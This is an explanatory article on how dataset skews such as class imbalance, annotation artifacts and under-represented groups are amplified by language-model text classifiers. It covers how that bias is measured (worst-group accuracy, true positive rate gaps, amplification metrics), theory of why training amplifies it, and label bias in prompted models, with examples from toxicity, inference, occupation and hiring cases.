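# How language models amplify dataset bias in text classification, and how it is reduced in the data or in training

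## How a language model becomes a text classifier, and what counts as bias in one

A text classifier is a program that gives each text a label from a fixed list. It might label a comment as toxic or not toxic, a film review as positive or negative, or a biography with an occupation. Many classifiers now start from a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict words from very large amounts of text. Developers adapt the model with a smaller set of examples that people have labelled, or describe the task to it in words.

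Labelled datasets are rarely balanced. Some labels are far more common than others, some groups of people appear mostly under one label, and some words are incidentally associated with particular labels. A classifier learns these patterns along with the task, and its predictions can be more skewed than the true labels, which is called bias amplification. Bias in this sense is a property of data and predictions, whether or not anyone intended it.

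### Three routes from model to classifier

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, that reflects the token and its context.

The first route, fine-tuning, adds a small classification layer on top of the network and trains it on labelled examples, usually along with some or all of the original network. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) gives a typical recipe for models that read from left to right. The last token's representation can draw on everything before it, so it serves as a summary of the text. The new layer multiplies this summary by a table of weights and adds a constant, producing one raw score, called a logit, for each label. On a patent task with five classes, a three-billion-parameter Llama model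 with only 12 million trainable parameters reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.860. A version of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, reached 0.854 with all 346 million of its parameters trained. Yousefiramandi and Cooney also fine-tuned models to write out the label as text, and found no statistically significant difference between the best models of each type.

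A method that needs less compute keeps the language model frozen and uses it only to turn texts into numbers. *Unibuc* (2026), an entry in a competition on detecting machine-written text, extracted last-layer embeddings from a small Qwen model, trained several classical classifiers on them and took a majority vote. The labelled data can shape only these small classifiers, because the language model does not change after pretraining.

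Prompting needs no training. The user writes a prompt containing the text and perhaps a question, then compares the logits that the model gives to label words, such as "positive" and "negative", as the next token. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording matters. A Llama 3.1 model classifying the sentiment of film reviews averaged 69% accuracy with ten bare prompts and 85% with ten prompts that stated the task and the allowed labels, though two other Llama models did worse with the fuller prompts on the same reviews. Part of the reason for this sensitivity is that the model may give both label words a very low probability, which makes the choice between them close to random. A prompted model can also favour one label word regardless of the text, which is called label bias.

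Prompting has not replaced fine-tuning. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment, but fine-tuned models beat most prompted models on genre and topic. Labels for those two tasks follow specific guidelines that a general model was not necessarily trained on.

### Standard training, with numbers

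Suppose a toxicity classifier gives a comment a logit of 2 for "not toxic" and 0 for "toxic". The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. That gives 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, for "not toxic" and 0.12 for "toxic". The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it is 0.13 if the correct label is "not toxic" and 2.13 if it is "toxic".

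Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all N training examples as small as possible:

average loss = (1/N) × Σ −log p(correct label of example i | text of example i)

Suppose a classifier ignores the text and gives the logits above to ten comments, nine harmless and one toxic. Its average loss is (9 × 0.13 + 2.13)/10, or about 0.33. A classifier that gives both labels equal logits has an average loss of 0.69. So a classifier can more than halve its loss by favouring the common label, without using the text at all. The formula also weights every example equally and has no term for groups, so a classifier can do badly on a rare kind of example without raising the average much.

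### Three kinds of skew

Civil Comments, a collection of nearly two million comments from news sites, shows three different kinds of skew at once.

- **Class imbalance:** some labels are much more frequent than others. About 11% of the comments are toxic, according to *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020).
- **Under-represented groups:** a group is a subset of examples that share an attribute, such as an identity mentioned in the text, often crossed with the label. Fewer than 4% of the training comments in the version of the data built by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, mention Black identity.
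- **Features correlated with a label:** about 28% of the comments that mention Black identity carry the toxic label, as *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* also reports, against the 11% overall.

A group's rarity in the data and its correlation with a label are separate problems, though the same group often has both. In the test data of Koh and colleagues, comments mentioning one of the smaller religions are rarer than comments mentioning Black identity (3,500 against 4,872), yet only 15% of them are toxic, compared with 32% of those mentioning Black identity. Collecting more comments about a group would fix its rarity but could leave the correlation unchanged.

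*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines a spurious correlation as a label *y* and an attribute *a* for which P(Y = *y* | A = *a*) differs from P(Y = *y*) in the training data. Taken literally, this definition also covers insults, which are good evidence of toxicity. A predictive feature is a shortcut only if it is not part of what the task is meant to measure, and somebody has to make that judgement. Examples are bias-aligned if the shortcut gives the right label and bias-conflicting if it gives the wrong one.

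A correlation in the data also does not prove that a trained classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this by editing a suspect feature out of a text while keeping the meaning, then checking whether the prediction changed. In one dataset, ten features passed their statistical screening. BERT depended on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT trained on the same examples, depended on six.

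### Who wrote the text, who labelled it, what was kept

The best-known case of skew introduced by the people who write the examples is in natural language inference. In this task, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

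Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier got 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI, compared with about 34% and 35% for always guessing the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts and attribute them to routines that workers used to write quickly. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. For entailed hypotheses, workers used more general words, such as "animal" for "dog". For neutral ones, they added a purpose or a cause. The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged this. For a premise about two dogs running through a field, the sample entailed hypothesis was that there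 are animals outdoors, and the sample neutral one was that some puppies are running to catch a stick. No single word explains much, since none of the five words most tied to contradiction in MNLI appears in more than 8% of the contradictions. The bias comes from many small artifacts in how words are distributed across the labels, even though no individual example is wrong.

Models built for the task relied on the same clues. The best of three models retrained on SNLI scored 93% on test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 73% on the rest. Other inference datasets have the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a parallel study by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label in six of ten datasets. Later work on MNLI often uses negation to define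 groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021), for example, forms six groups by combining each of the three labels with whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing".

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes a second shortcut in MNLI, which is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Of the training examples with this overlap, 2,158 are labelled entailment and 261 are not. To expose models that rely on the shortcut, the paper introduces HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the rule gives the wrong answer on half of them. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". HANS also tests two narrower versions of the rule, one for hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise and one for those that are a complete grammatical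 unit of it.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, and all four did well on its ordinary test set, which is in-distribution, meaning drawn the same way as the training data. HANS is out-of-distribution because the shortcut no longer predicts the label there. On the pairs where the rule fails, the models mostly scored below 10%, while random guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% when the only change between the sentences was that the subject and object were swapped. McCoy and colleagues attribute these failures mostly to the training data, because other work had found that BERT handles subjects and verbs well.

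Toxicity labels depend on the annotators as much as on the people who wrote the comments. The Civil Comments platform closed in 2017 and released its comments for research. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that Jigsaw, a Google unit, then showed each comment to ten annotators, and some to more than a hundred. The raw score is the fraction of annotators who called the comment toxic. CivilComments-WILDS, the version by Koh and colleagues that most later sections rely on, converts this score to a yes-or-no label by majority vote, so a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic gets the same label as one that all ten did. Koh and colleagues point out that annotators may disagree more often over comments about some identities, which would make the labels for those groups noisier. The dataset has 448,000 comments and marks whether each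 one mentions any of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), but these marks don't identify the writer.

Selection shaped the third dataset, Bias in Bios, introduced in the 2019 paper of the same name by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues. They searched a public archive of web pages for English lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, which left 397,340 biographies, from 118,400 of professors down to 1,406 of rappers. The classifier has to predict the occupation from the biography without its first sentence, and the pronouns supply a binary gender label. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that people with a third-person biography online are not a cross-section of the workforce. The way the biographies are written also contributes to the bias. After the researchers deleted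 first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr", a classifier could still guess the subject's gender 68% of the time in a sample balanced by gender and occupation.

### Measuring bias group by group

An invented example illustrates the two measures that recur in this literature. Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 biographies into surgeons and everyone else.

| Group | Biographies | Correct | Accuracy |
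| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men, surgeons | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Women, surgeons | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Men, other occupations | 420 | 399 | 95% |
| Women, other occupations | 480 | 468 | 97.5% |

Overall accuracy is 94.1%, but a classifier that never answered "surgeon" would score 90%. The true positive rate is the share of surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons, which is 80% for men and 50% for women. The true positive rate gap is the difference between the two, 30 percentage points against women. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in the last column, 50%. If the classifier missed all twenty women surgeons instead of ten, overall accuracy would fall by only one percentage point.

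Splitting the results by gender alone would hide the problem and make the classifier look more accurate on women. Its accuracy is 95.6% on all the women and 92.6% on all the men, because most of the women are not surgeons and the classifier rarely mistakes them for surgeons. Koh and colleagues therefore split each of their eight identities by label, which gives 16 groups.

The real numbers are similar to the invented ones. One simple classifier in the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified. On CivilComments-WILDS, Koh and colleagues fine-tuned a small BERT model by standard training and got 92.2% average accuracy and 56.0% worst-group accuracy. The gap has not closed since. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), which defines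 its groups slightly differently, the lowest group accuracy was 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black identity, which means the classifier flagged more than half of them as toxic.

Worst-group accuracy has its own weaknesses. It is measured on small groups, so it varies more between training runs. Across five runs by Koh and colleagues, its standard deviation was 3.6 points, compared with 0.1 for average accuracy. It also gives equal weight to removing a harmless comment and leaving up a toxic one, which a platform might not. And if the labels for one group are noisier, some of the gap would remain even for a classifier that used no shortcut.

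### Hiring and content moderation

An important pending case on hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. More than 15,000 people have since joined a collective claim of age discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company asked the judge on November 10 to break up that collective and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. One of the disputed features compares a résumé with a job posting, which is similar to predicting an occupation from a biography. If such a tool had a true positive rate gap, it would miss suitable candidates from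 one group more often than equally suitable candidates from another.

The claims remain unproven. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions and there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the collective. It also says that two different companies built the disputed features on different data, and that customers configure them themselves. If so, no single error rate describes the product, and anyone looking for a gap would have to measure it separately for each feature and perhaps for each employer.

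Content moderation affects far more people. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI was already doing half of its content review by June 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports these complaints and Meta's reply that, in its latest tests, the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more actual violations.

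Both sides could be right, because mistakes could fall by 13% overall while rising in a language with few users. An average over all posts depends mostly on the languages with the most posts, just as overall accuracy in the table depends mostly on people who are not surgeons. Settling the dispute would require error rates for each language, with wrongly removed posts counted separately from missed violations.

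## How training makes a skew in the labelled data larger

The toxicity classifier that ignored the text and favoured "not toxic" because nine comments in ten were harmless has its lowest loss when it gives "not toxic" a probability of 0.9, which matches the data. But a moderation system normally gives each comment its most probable label, so it labels all ten comments "not toxic". The share of "not toxic" labels rises from 90% in the data to 100% in the predictions, even though the probabilities were right.

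Real classifiers use the text, so they rarely amplify the skew this much. Some of their amplification still comes from this last step, and the rest comes from what they learn poorly or late in training.

### Measuring amplification

For a task with two labels, coded 0 and 1, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, define amplification as the expected prediction minus the expected label:

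amplification = E[predicted label − true label]

The E stands for an average over all the examples the classifier might be given. If 75% of examples belong to class 1 and the classifier assigns 80% to it, the amplification is 0.05, or five percentage points. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a classifier can make many mistakes and still have zero amplification. The definition depends only on how often each label occurs, not on which group an example belongs to.

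Other researchers measure the link between a group and a label, starting with photographs. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label the activity in a picture and the person doing it. For each activity, they compared women's share of the people in the training data with their share in the predictions for new pictures. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the predictions. Across all activities, the share of the gender that was in the majority in the training data rose by an average of 5.0 points, and by 7.2 points where that gender made up more than 70%. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, so the average reflects large shifts in some of them.

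Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in this measure. The measure treats a label as linked to men whenever men are more than half of its examples, even if men are more than half of the whole dataset. The second image collection that Zhao and colleagues used had about two and a half times as many men as women. Men appeared in 56% of its pictures with ovens, which is less than their overall share, so ovens were associated with women. When the model strengthened that association, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

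The measure also mixes two kinds of error. Men's share of the pictures with keyboards was 70% in the data and 83% in the predictions. The model could have predicted keyboards too often in pictures of men, or men too often in pictures of keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that it under-predicted keyboards in pictures of men and over-predicted men in pictures of keyboards, so the increase came from its gender predictions.

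Most of the average amplification in that collection came from the model over-predicting men, the majority class, rather than from many separate links between gender and objects. The model labelled 75.6% of the people as men, compared with 71.2% in the data. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the decision threshold so that the two figures matched, measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

A text classifier usually predicts nobody's gender, so only one direction matters, which is whether belonging to a group changes how often a text gets a label. For each group and label, the measure that Wang and Russakovsky propose starts from this difference:

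change = P(classifier assigns the label | group) − P(label is correct | group)

A change counts as positive if it strengthens an existing link between the group and the label, and as negative if it weakens the link. The score is the average of these changes over groups and labels.

The invented surgeon classifier from the previous section shows how much the results of these measures can differ. It labelled 85 men and 22 women as surgeons, including 21 men and 12 women who had other occupations.

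| Quantity | True labels | Predictions | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgeons as a share of all biographies | 10.0% | 10.7% | +0.7 |
| Men's share of the surgeons | 80.0% | 79.4% | −0.6 |
| Surgeons as a share of the men | 16.0% | 17.0% | +1.0 |
| Surgeons as a share of the women | 4.0% | 4.4% | +0.4 |

The true positive rate gap is 30 points, but the amplification measures show little or no amplification. The definition by Leino and colleagues gives 0.7 points, and the measure by Zhao and colleagues gives a small reduction because men's share fell. For the surgeon label, the directional measure gives 0.3 points, because the rise among men counts as amplification and the rise among women counts against it.

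Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, derive a formula that explains the mismatch. They study the automated scoring of written science answers and ask whether the gap in high scores between English learners and other students grows in the predictions. Within any group, the predicted rate of a label minus the true rate equals the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives. It follows that:

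growth of the gap = (false positives in group A − false positives in group B) + (false negatives in group B − false negatives in group A)

Here A is the group that gets the label more often, and each term is a share of the whole group. In the surgeon example, false positives are 4.2% of the men and 2.4% of the women, which adds 1.8 points. False negatives are 2.0% of the women and 3.2% of the men, which subtracts 1.2 points. The women surgeons whom the classifier misses have little effect on the score because only 20 of the 500 women are surgeons. A low amplification score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier treats a rare group well.

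A classifier that makes no errors has zero amplification on all of these measures, however skewed the labels are. The measures are therefore useful for isolating what training adds, but using them means accepting the labels as correct. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, even though it wrongly rated people as high-risk much more often in one of two racial groups than in the other. They warn against using the measure where labels reflect past discrimination, as arrest records do.

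Amplification is also hard to measure on balanced data, where every group has the same true rate of a label and there is no existing link between group and label to strengthen. A classifier that favours one group can score zero on the directional measure, because the rise in that group's predicted rate cancels the fall in the other's. *DPA* (2024) reviews earlier measures and reports that none could tell amplification from reduction in a given direction on a balanced dataset. This matters because balanced data can still produce biased classifiers, as later results show.

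### Why the best possible classifier still amplifies

Leino and colleagues show that even a classifier that had unlimited data and made the best use of it could amplify a class imbalance, and they calculate by how much in a simple case. In this case, the features are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution within each class, with the same spread in both. All the evidence about an example then reduces to a single score, which has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The mean score is 0 for class 0 and D for class 1, so D is the distance between the class means in standard deviations.

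Let p be the proportion of examples in class 1. The most accurate rule picks class 1 whenever the score is above a cut-off:

cut-off = D/2 − ln(p/(1 − p))/D

With equal classes, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the means. If class 1 is more common, the cut-off moves towards class 0 and can pass beyond it. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An example from class 0 falls below the cut-off with probability Φ(cut-off), and an example from class 1 does so with probability Φ(cut-off − D). Subtracting both from the total gives the result that Leino and colleagues state as their Proposition 1:

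share predicted as class 1 = 1 − (1 − p) × Φ(cut-off) − p × Φ(cut-off − D)

Amplification is this share minus p. The table gives its value for p = 0.75. The last row shows the result of moving the cut-off until exactly 75% of the predictions are class 1.

| | Means 0.5 standard deviations apart | Means 2 standard deviations apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-off | −1.95 | 0.45 |
| Class 1 examples recognised | 99.3% | 93.9% |
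| Class 0 examples recognised | 2.6% | 67.4% |
| Share predicted as class 1 | 98.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy | 75.1% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy with amplification removed | 68.8% | 87.0% |

An example in the middle of class 0 shows why the left-hand column is so extreme. When the class means are half a standard deviation apart, the example's score is only 1.13 times as likely in class 0 as in class 1. Class 1 is three times as common, so the example still has a 73% chance of belonging to class 1. When the means are two standard deviations apart, the score is 7.4 times as likely in class 0, which outweighs the imbalance.

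For the same reason, removing this part of the amplification lowers accuracy. To bring the share of class 1 back to 75%, the classifier has to relabel as class 0 some examples that more probably belong to class 1, and most of those changes are errors. Leino and colleagues call this part unavoidable, which is true only if accuracy is the goal. The loss in accuracy is more than six points when the features are weakly predictive and about a third of a point when they are strongly predictive. A developer who cares more about the rare class can accept that loss by correcting for class frequency.

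Four real datasets roughly followed the formula. On a dataset about drug use, with a majority class of 78% and class means 0.86 standard deviations apart, the classifier over-predicted the majority by 12 points, compared with about 16 under the formula. On a dataset of banknotes, with a majority of 56% and class means 1.87 standard deviations apart, it over-predicted the majority by 4 points, compared with about 1 under the formula. None of the four datasets contains text, but class imbalance should also distort predictions most on texts that are hard to classify, such as short or ambiguous comments, because they provide little information beyond the base rate.

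If the classes are equally common, the formula gives zero amplification for any distance between the means. If a model trained on balanced data still predicts one class too often, there must be another cause.

### Weak features and too little data

Leino and colleagues identify one cause of bias amplification in how gradient descent handles weak features. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A feature is weak if its values differ only slightly between the classes compared with how much they vary within each class.

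One experiment used synthetic data with two equally common classes. Each class had one strong feature pointing to it, and many weak features all pointed to class 1. The best possible classifier would give each weak feature a very small weight and would show no amplification. Classifiers trained by gradient descent on 100 to 1,000 examples gave the weak features too much weight. Each excess was small, but together they made the classifiers over-predict class 1. With 1,000 weak features, one version of the experiment showed 24 points of amplification at 75% accuracy.

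More training data shrank the effect, because the weights moved towards their ideal values. The effect also depended on the training procedure, and some other ways of fitting a linear classifier to the same kind of data produced little of it. So this part of the amplification is an error introduced by training, and removing it need not reduce accuracy.

To test this on a deep network, Leino and colleagues treated its last layer as a linear classifier over the features that the earlier layers computed. A network that labelled celebrity photographs as "attractive" or not over-predicted the majority label by 7.7 points, although the classes were almost exactly balanced. Deleting the weak features from the last layer cut the excess to 0.2 points, and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%.

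A fine-tuned text classifier also ends in a linear layer, and text has many weak features, such as the annotation artifacts in natural language inference. But the direct evidence from text is limited. In the study's only text dataset, newsgroup posts about PCs and Macs, 61% of the features leaned towards one class, yet the amplification was only 1.6 points. Deleting weak features reduced the amplification to 1.4 points and lowered accuracy by one point.

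### Why rare examples are learned late

Standard training gives every example the same weight, so a group's influence on each adjustment depends on its size. Wang and colleagues write the gradient, the direction of the next adjustment, as a sum over groups:

gradient of the average loss = Σ (group's share of the data) × (gradient of the group's own average loss)

In their data, fewer than 1% of all answers were high-scoring answers by English learners. The model therefore learns what a good answer looks like almost entirely from other students, and it may treat those students' typical phrasing as part of what makes an answer good. But the small weight of English learners' good answers in training does not have to cause permanent harm, since a large network can eventually fit rare examples as well as common ones.

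Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, study how long that takes. They split the total loss into two parts:

total loss = majority loss + minority loss

The majority and minority losses are each a sum over that group's examples divided by the size of the whole dataset, so the minority loss is small. Training on the majority loss alone would settle at a solution that ignores the minority, which Bachoc and colleagues call "stereotypical". Training on the total loss should settle at a solution that reflects all the data. They prove that under strong imbalance these two kinds of solution come in pairs that lie close together. The distance between the two solutions in a pair is at most proportional to how strongly the minority loss can pull on the parameters, divided by how sharply the majority loss curves.

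Training moves slowly from the stereotypical solution to the best solution for the full data because the two are close together. Their simplest example has a single parameter *x*, a majority loss of *x*²/2 and a minority loss of 0.01 × (*x* − *c*)²/2. The majority loss is lowest at *x* = 0, the stereotypical solution, and the total loss is lowest at *x* = 0.0099*c*. Suppose that training starts at *x* = −2*c* and that each step moves *x* by a hundredth of the slope. Reaching the stereotypical solution takes about 525 steps. The remaining gap is about two hundred times shorter, but closing 99% of it takes roughly another 455 steps because the slope flattens near the solution.

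In an image experiment with about 3% minority examples, a network was first trained on the majority alone and then switched to all the data. It took 469 epochs, or passes through the training data, to reach the full-data solution, even though its parameters moved by only 0.6% of their overall size. That starting point was deliberately bad. From an ordinary random start, the network took about 140 epochs to reach 99% accuracy on the minority, compared with about 100 to reach 99% over all examples.

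The delay varied between tasks. On census data in which high-income women made up 3% of the training set, accuracy on this group took about five times as long to reach 90% as overall accuracy did. On satellite images with a similar imbalance, accuracy on the minority took 45% longer. In a comparison of seven image models, larger networks had shorter delays, but all seven had some delay when the imbalance was strong.

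None of these experiments used text, and fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, which may shorten the delay. The closest evidence from text is in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), which tracked BERT as it trained on MNLI. Average accuracy stopped rising at around epoch 5. Accuracy on the rare examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut, like those in HANS, kept rising until around epoch 10. The training loss on these rare examples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

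Many fine-tuning runs last only a few epochs, and developers often stop when average accuracy on held-out data levels off. In the BERT experiment, stopping then would have ended training halfway through the period in which accuracy on the rare examples was still improving. Training for a few more epochs takes little extra compute, but it may not improve accuracy on new examples. Bachoc and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on the training examples, and a network can memorise rare examples without learning a rule that works on new ones.

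### When amplification grows

The most systematic experiments on this question, by Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), also used images. They divided pictures into two classes and inverted the colours of some to create two artificial groups. They set the strength of the link between group and class by inverting more pictures in one class than in the other. They then applied Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure.

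With no link in the data, there was no amplification. With a partial link, the networks consistently amplified it. The amount depended on several things:

- **Capacity:** very small and very large networks both amplified more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network has to rely on whatever is easiest to detect, in this case the inversion. A large one has room to learn both the object and the inversion, and uses the inversion to become more confident.
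- **Regularisation:** a penalty on large weights had the same two-sided effect. The setting with the least amplification was almost three times as strong as the one with the best accuracy, so tuning for accuracy alone would miss it.
- **Overconfidence:** among the larger networks, amplification rose along with overconfidence, meaning that a network's stated probabilities were higher than its actual accuracy. Among the smaller ones, it fell as overconfidence rose. The link was weak overall.
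- **Amount of data:** beyond a certain size, more training data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced less of it, probably because the networks had not picked up the link at all.

Amplification was strongest early in training. The networks quickly became accurate on pictures whose group matched their class (bias-aligned) and improved only slowly on the others (bias-conflicting). To find out why, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect whether a picture was inverted and the objects served as the groups. Early training then weakened the link between group and class. In another experiment, they blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group, and amplification appeared when the group was easier to see than the class.

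This finding is probably the most useful one for text, because many shortcuts in text are much easier to detect than the property the classifier is meant to predict. A classifier can detect the word "never" or the name of a religion from one token, but may need the whole passage to recognise a contradiction or an insult. Group membership can be easy to detect even without such words. Wang and colleagues compared answers that had received the same score and found that a simple classifier using BERT's representations could separate English learners from other students. Given one answer from each group, it would correctly pick out the English learner's about 80% of the time. Hall and colleagues tested only two-class image tasks with artificial groups, so their exact settings may not suit a language model.

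Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, offer a mathematical account in which no shortcut is needed. They analyse ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and a simplified neural network built from it. Their definition of amplification differs from all those above:

amplification = (error gap between groups for one shared model) / (error gap between groups for two separate models)

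A value above 1 means that pooling the groups made the gap larger than the difficulty of each group would explain. This can happen even if the groups are the same size and no feature is spuriously correlated with a label. In the most closely analysed example, the relation between the features and the correct answer differs between the groups, and a single model has to fit both.

In this theory, whether a model amplifies the gap depends on how the numbers of parameters and features compare with the number of training examples. Models with more parameters than examples generally amplified the gap, and more so the longer they trained, while those with fewer generally reduced it. Amplification was especially large when the number of features was close to the number of examples.

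The advice to train longer now looks doubtful. Bachoc and colleagues recommend longer training and larger networks, but Subramonian and colleagues find that amplification grows with training time in large models. The findings conflict partly because they measure different things. Extra training clearly helps a network fit the minority examples it was trained on, but Subramonian and colleagues' theory concerns errors on new data. Hall and colleagues, who also tested on new data, saw amplification fall for most of training and then rise slightly near the end. Practitioners who know the groups can decide when to stop training by tracking each group's accuracy on held-out data.

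Pooling can also help. In one experiment by Subramonian and colleagues, the training labels were wrong for 5% of red digits and 25% of green ones. Separate models for each colour had very different error rates, but one shared model did about equally well on both colours because it learned the shapes from the cleaner red examples. Pooling might help in a similar way with toxicity data if annotators are less consistent about comments that mention certain identities. However, the theory describes a simplified network with no nonlinear steps and leaves out pretraining, so it differs greatly from a fine-tuned language model.

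### How missed surgeons compound an imbalance

Whatever causes a true positive rate gap, the gap has an arithmetical consequence for the people a classifier finds. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove it for occupations. Let π be women's share of the people in an occupation, and let TPR be the true positive rate for each gender. The women whom the classifier correctly recognises are π × TPR(women) of everyone in the occupation, and the men are (1 − π) × TPR(men). Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of women to men among the correct predictions:

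women / men = π/(1 − π) × TPR(women)/TPR(men)

Among the people a classifier identifies correctly, the ratio of women to men equals the ratio in the data multiplied by the classifier's recognition rate for women divided by its rate for men. If the classifier recognises women less often than men, the ratio is therefore lower than in the data. If women were already a minority, the imbalance gets worse, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call compounding.

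The formula accounts for the surgeon figures in the previous section. The test data contain 0.171 women for every man (14.6/85.4), and the true positive rate for women is 0.768 times the rate for men (54.5/71). Multiplying the two gives 0.131 women for every man among the correct predictions, so women make up 11.6% of that group.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested three classifiers on 28 occupations. The gap in true positive rate between women and men closely followed the gender balance of the occupation, with a correlation between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers. They tended to miss women in occupations dominated by men, such as surgery, and men in occupations dominated by women. Gendered words were part of the reason. When the researchers removed first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she", between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier.

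The effect accumulates if each round of predictions determines who is available for the next. If the surgeon rates stayed constant, women's share would fall to 4.4% after five rounds and 1.2% after ten. In a simulation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, the gap changed along with the share, and the imbalances also grew over time. Real professions take in new people every year, so these results indicate the direction of change more than its size. A related loop can form when one model is trained on another's output.

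The proof covers only correct predictions, and false positives can hide the loss. In the invented example, a recruiter searching for surgeons would get 107 names, 22 of them women (20.6%), slightly above women's true share of 20%. But 12 of those women are not surgeons. After the recruiter discards everyone who isn't a surgeon, 74 people remain, and 10 of them (13.5%) are women.

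## What pretraining and prompting add to the bias

A classifier built on a language model can be biased before it is trained on any labelled examples. During pretraining, the model learns which words are common, which words tend to follow others, and which words people use about women and men. Fine-tuning adds the skews of the labelled data to these patterns. If a prompted classifier uses no labelled data, its bias comes from the model's earlier training and from the prompt.

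Part of this bias is label bias, a preference for one label regardless of the text. Another part is the association of particular groups with particular labels, such as men with surgery. The two need separate tests because a model with strong label bias may perform equally badly for every group.

### Why some labels start ahead

The probability that a prompted model gives a label depends partly on the text and partly on how likely the label's words were to appear in that position anyway. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, measure the balance between two labels, A and B, with a quantity they call separation:

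separation = logit of A − logit of B = log(probability of A / probability of B)

The model answers A if the separation is above zero. Suppose that, when the review is left out of the prompt, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.73 and "negative" 0.27. The separation is then already 1, so the model still answers "positive" for a mildly negative review that lowers it by 0.6. The effect resembles the shifted cut-off in the previous section, which reflected how common each class was in the data, but this shift is unrelated to the data.

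The usual explanation for one label's head start is word frequency. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) gives the example of a sentiment task with the labels "good" and "atrocious", where the model leans towards "good" because that word was more frequent in its training text. Guo and Yuan tested this explanation on models that had come to predict one label almost regardless of the input. In 14 of these cases, one label word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, but the model favoured the more frequent word in only seven, no better than chance. The separation measured with no examples in the prompt was a better guide, matching the direction of the bias in 33 of 45 cases. Fourteen cases are too few to rule out frequency, but the results favour measuring a model's label preference directly over guessing it from word counts.

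Labels also differ in length. When a label has several tokens, its probability is a product:

P(label) = P(first token) × P(second token | first) × P(third token | first two) × …

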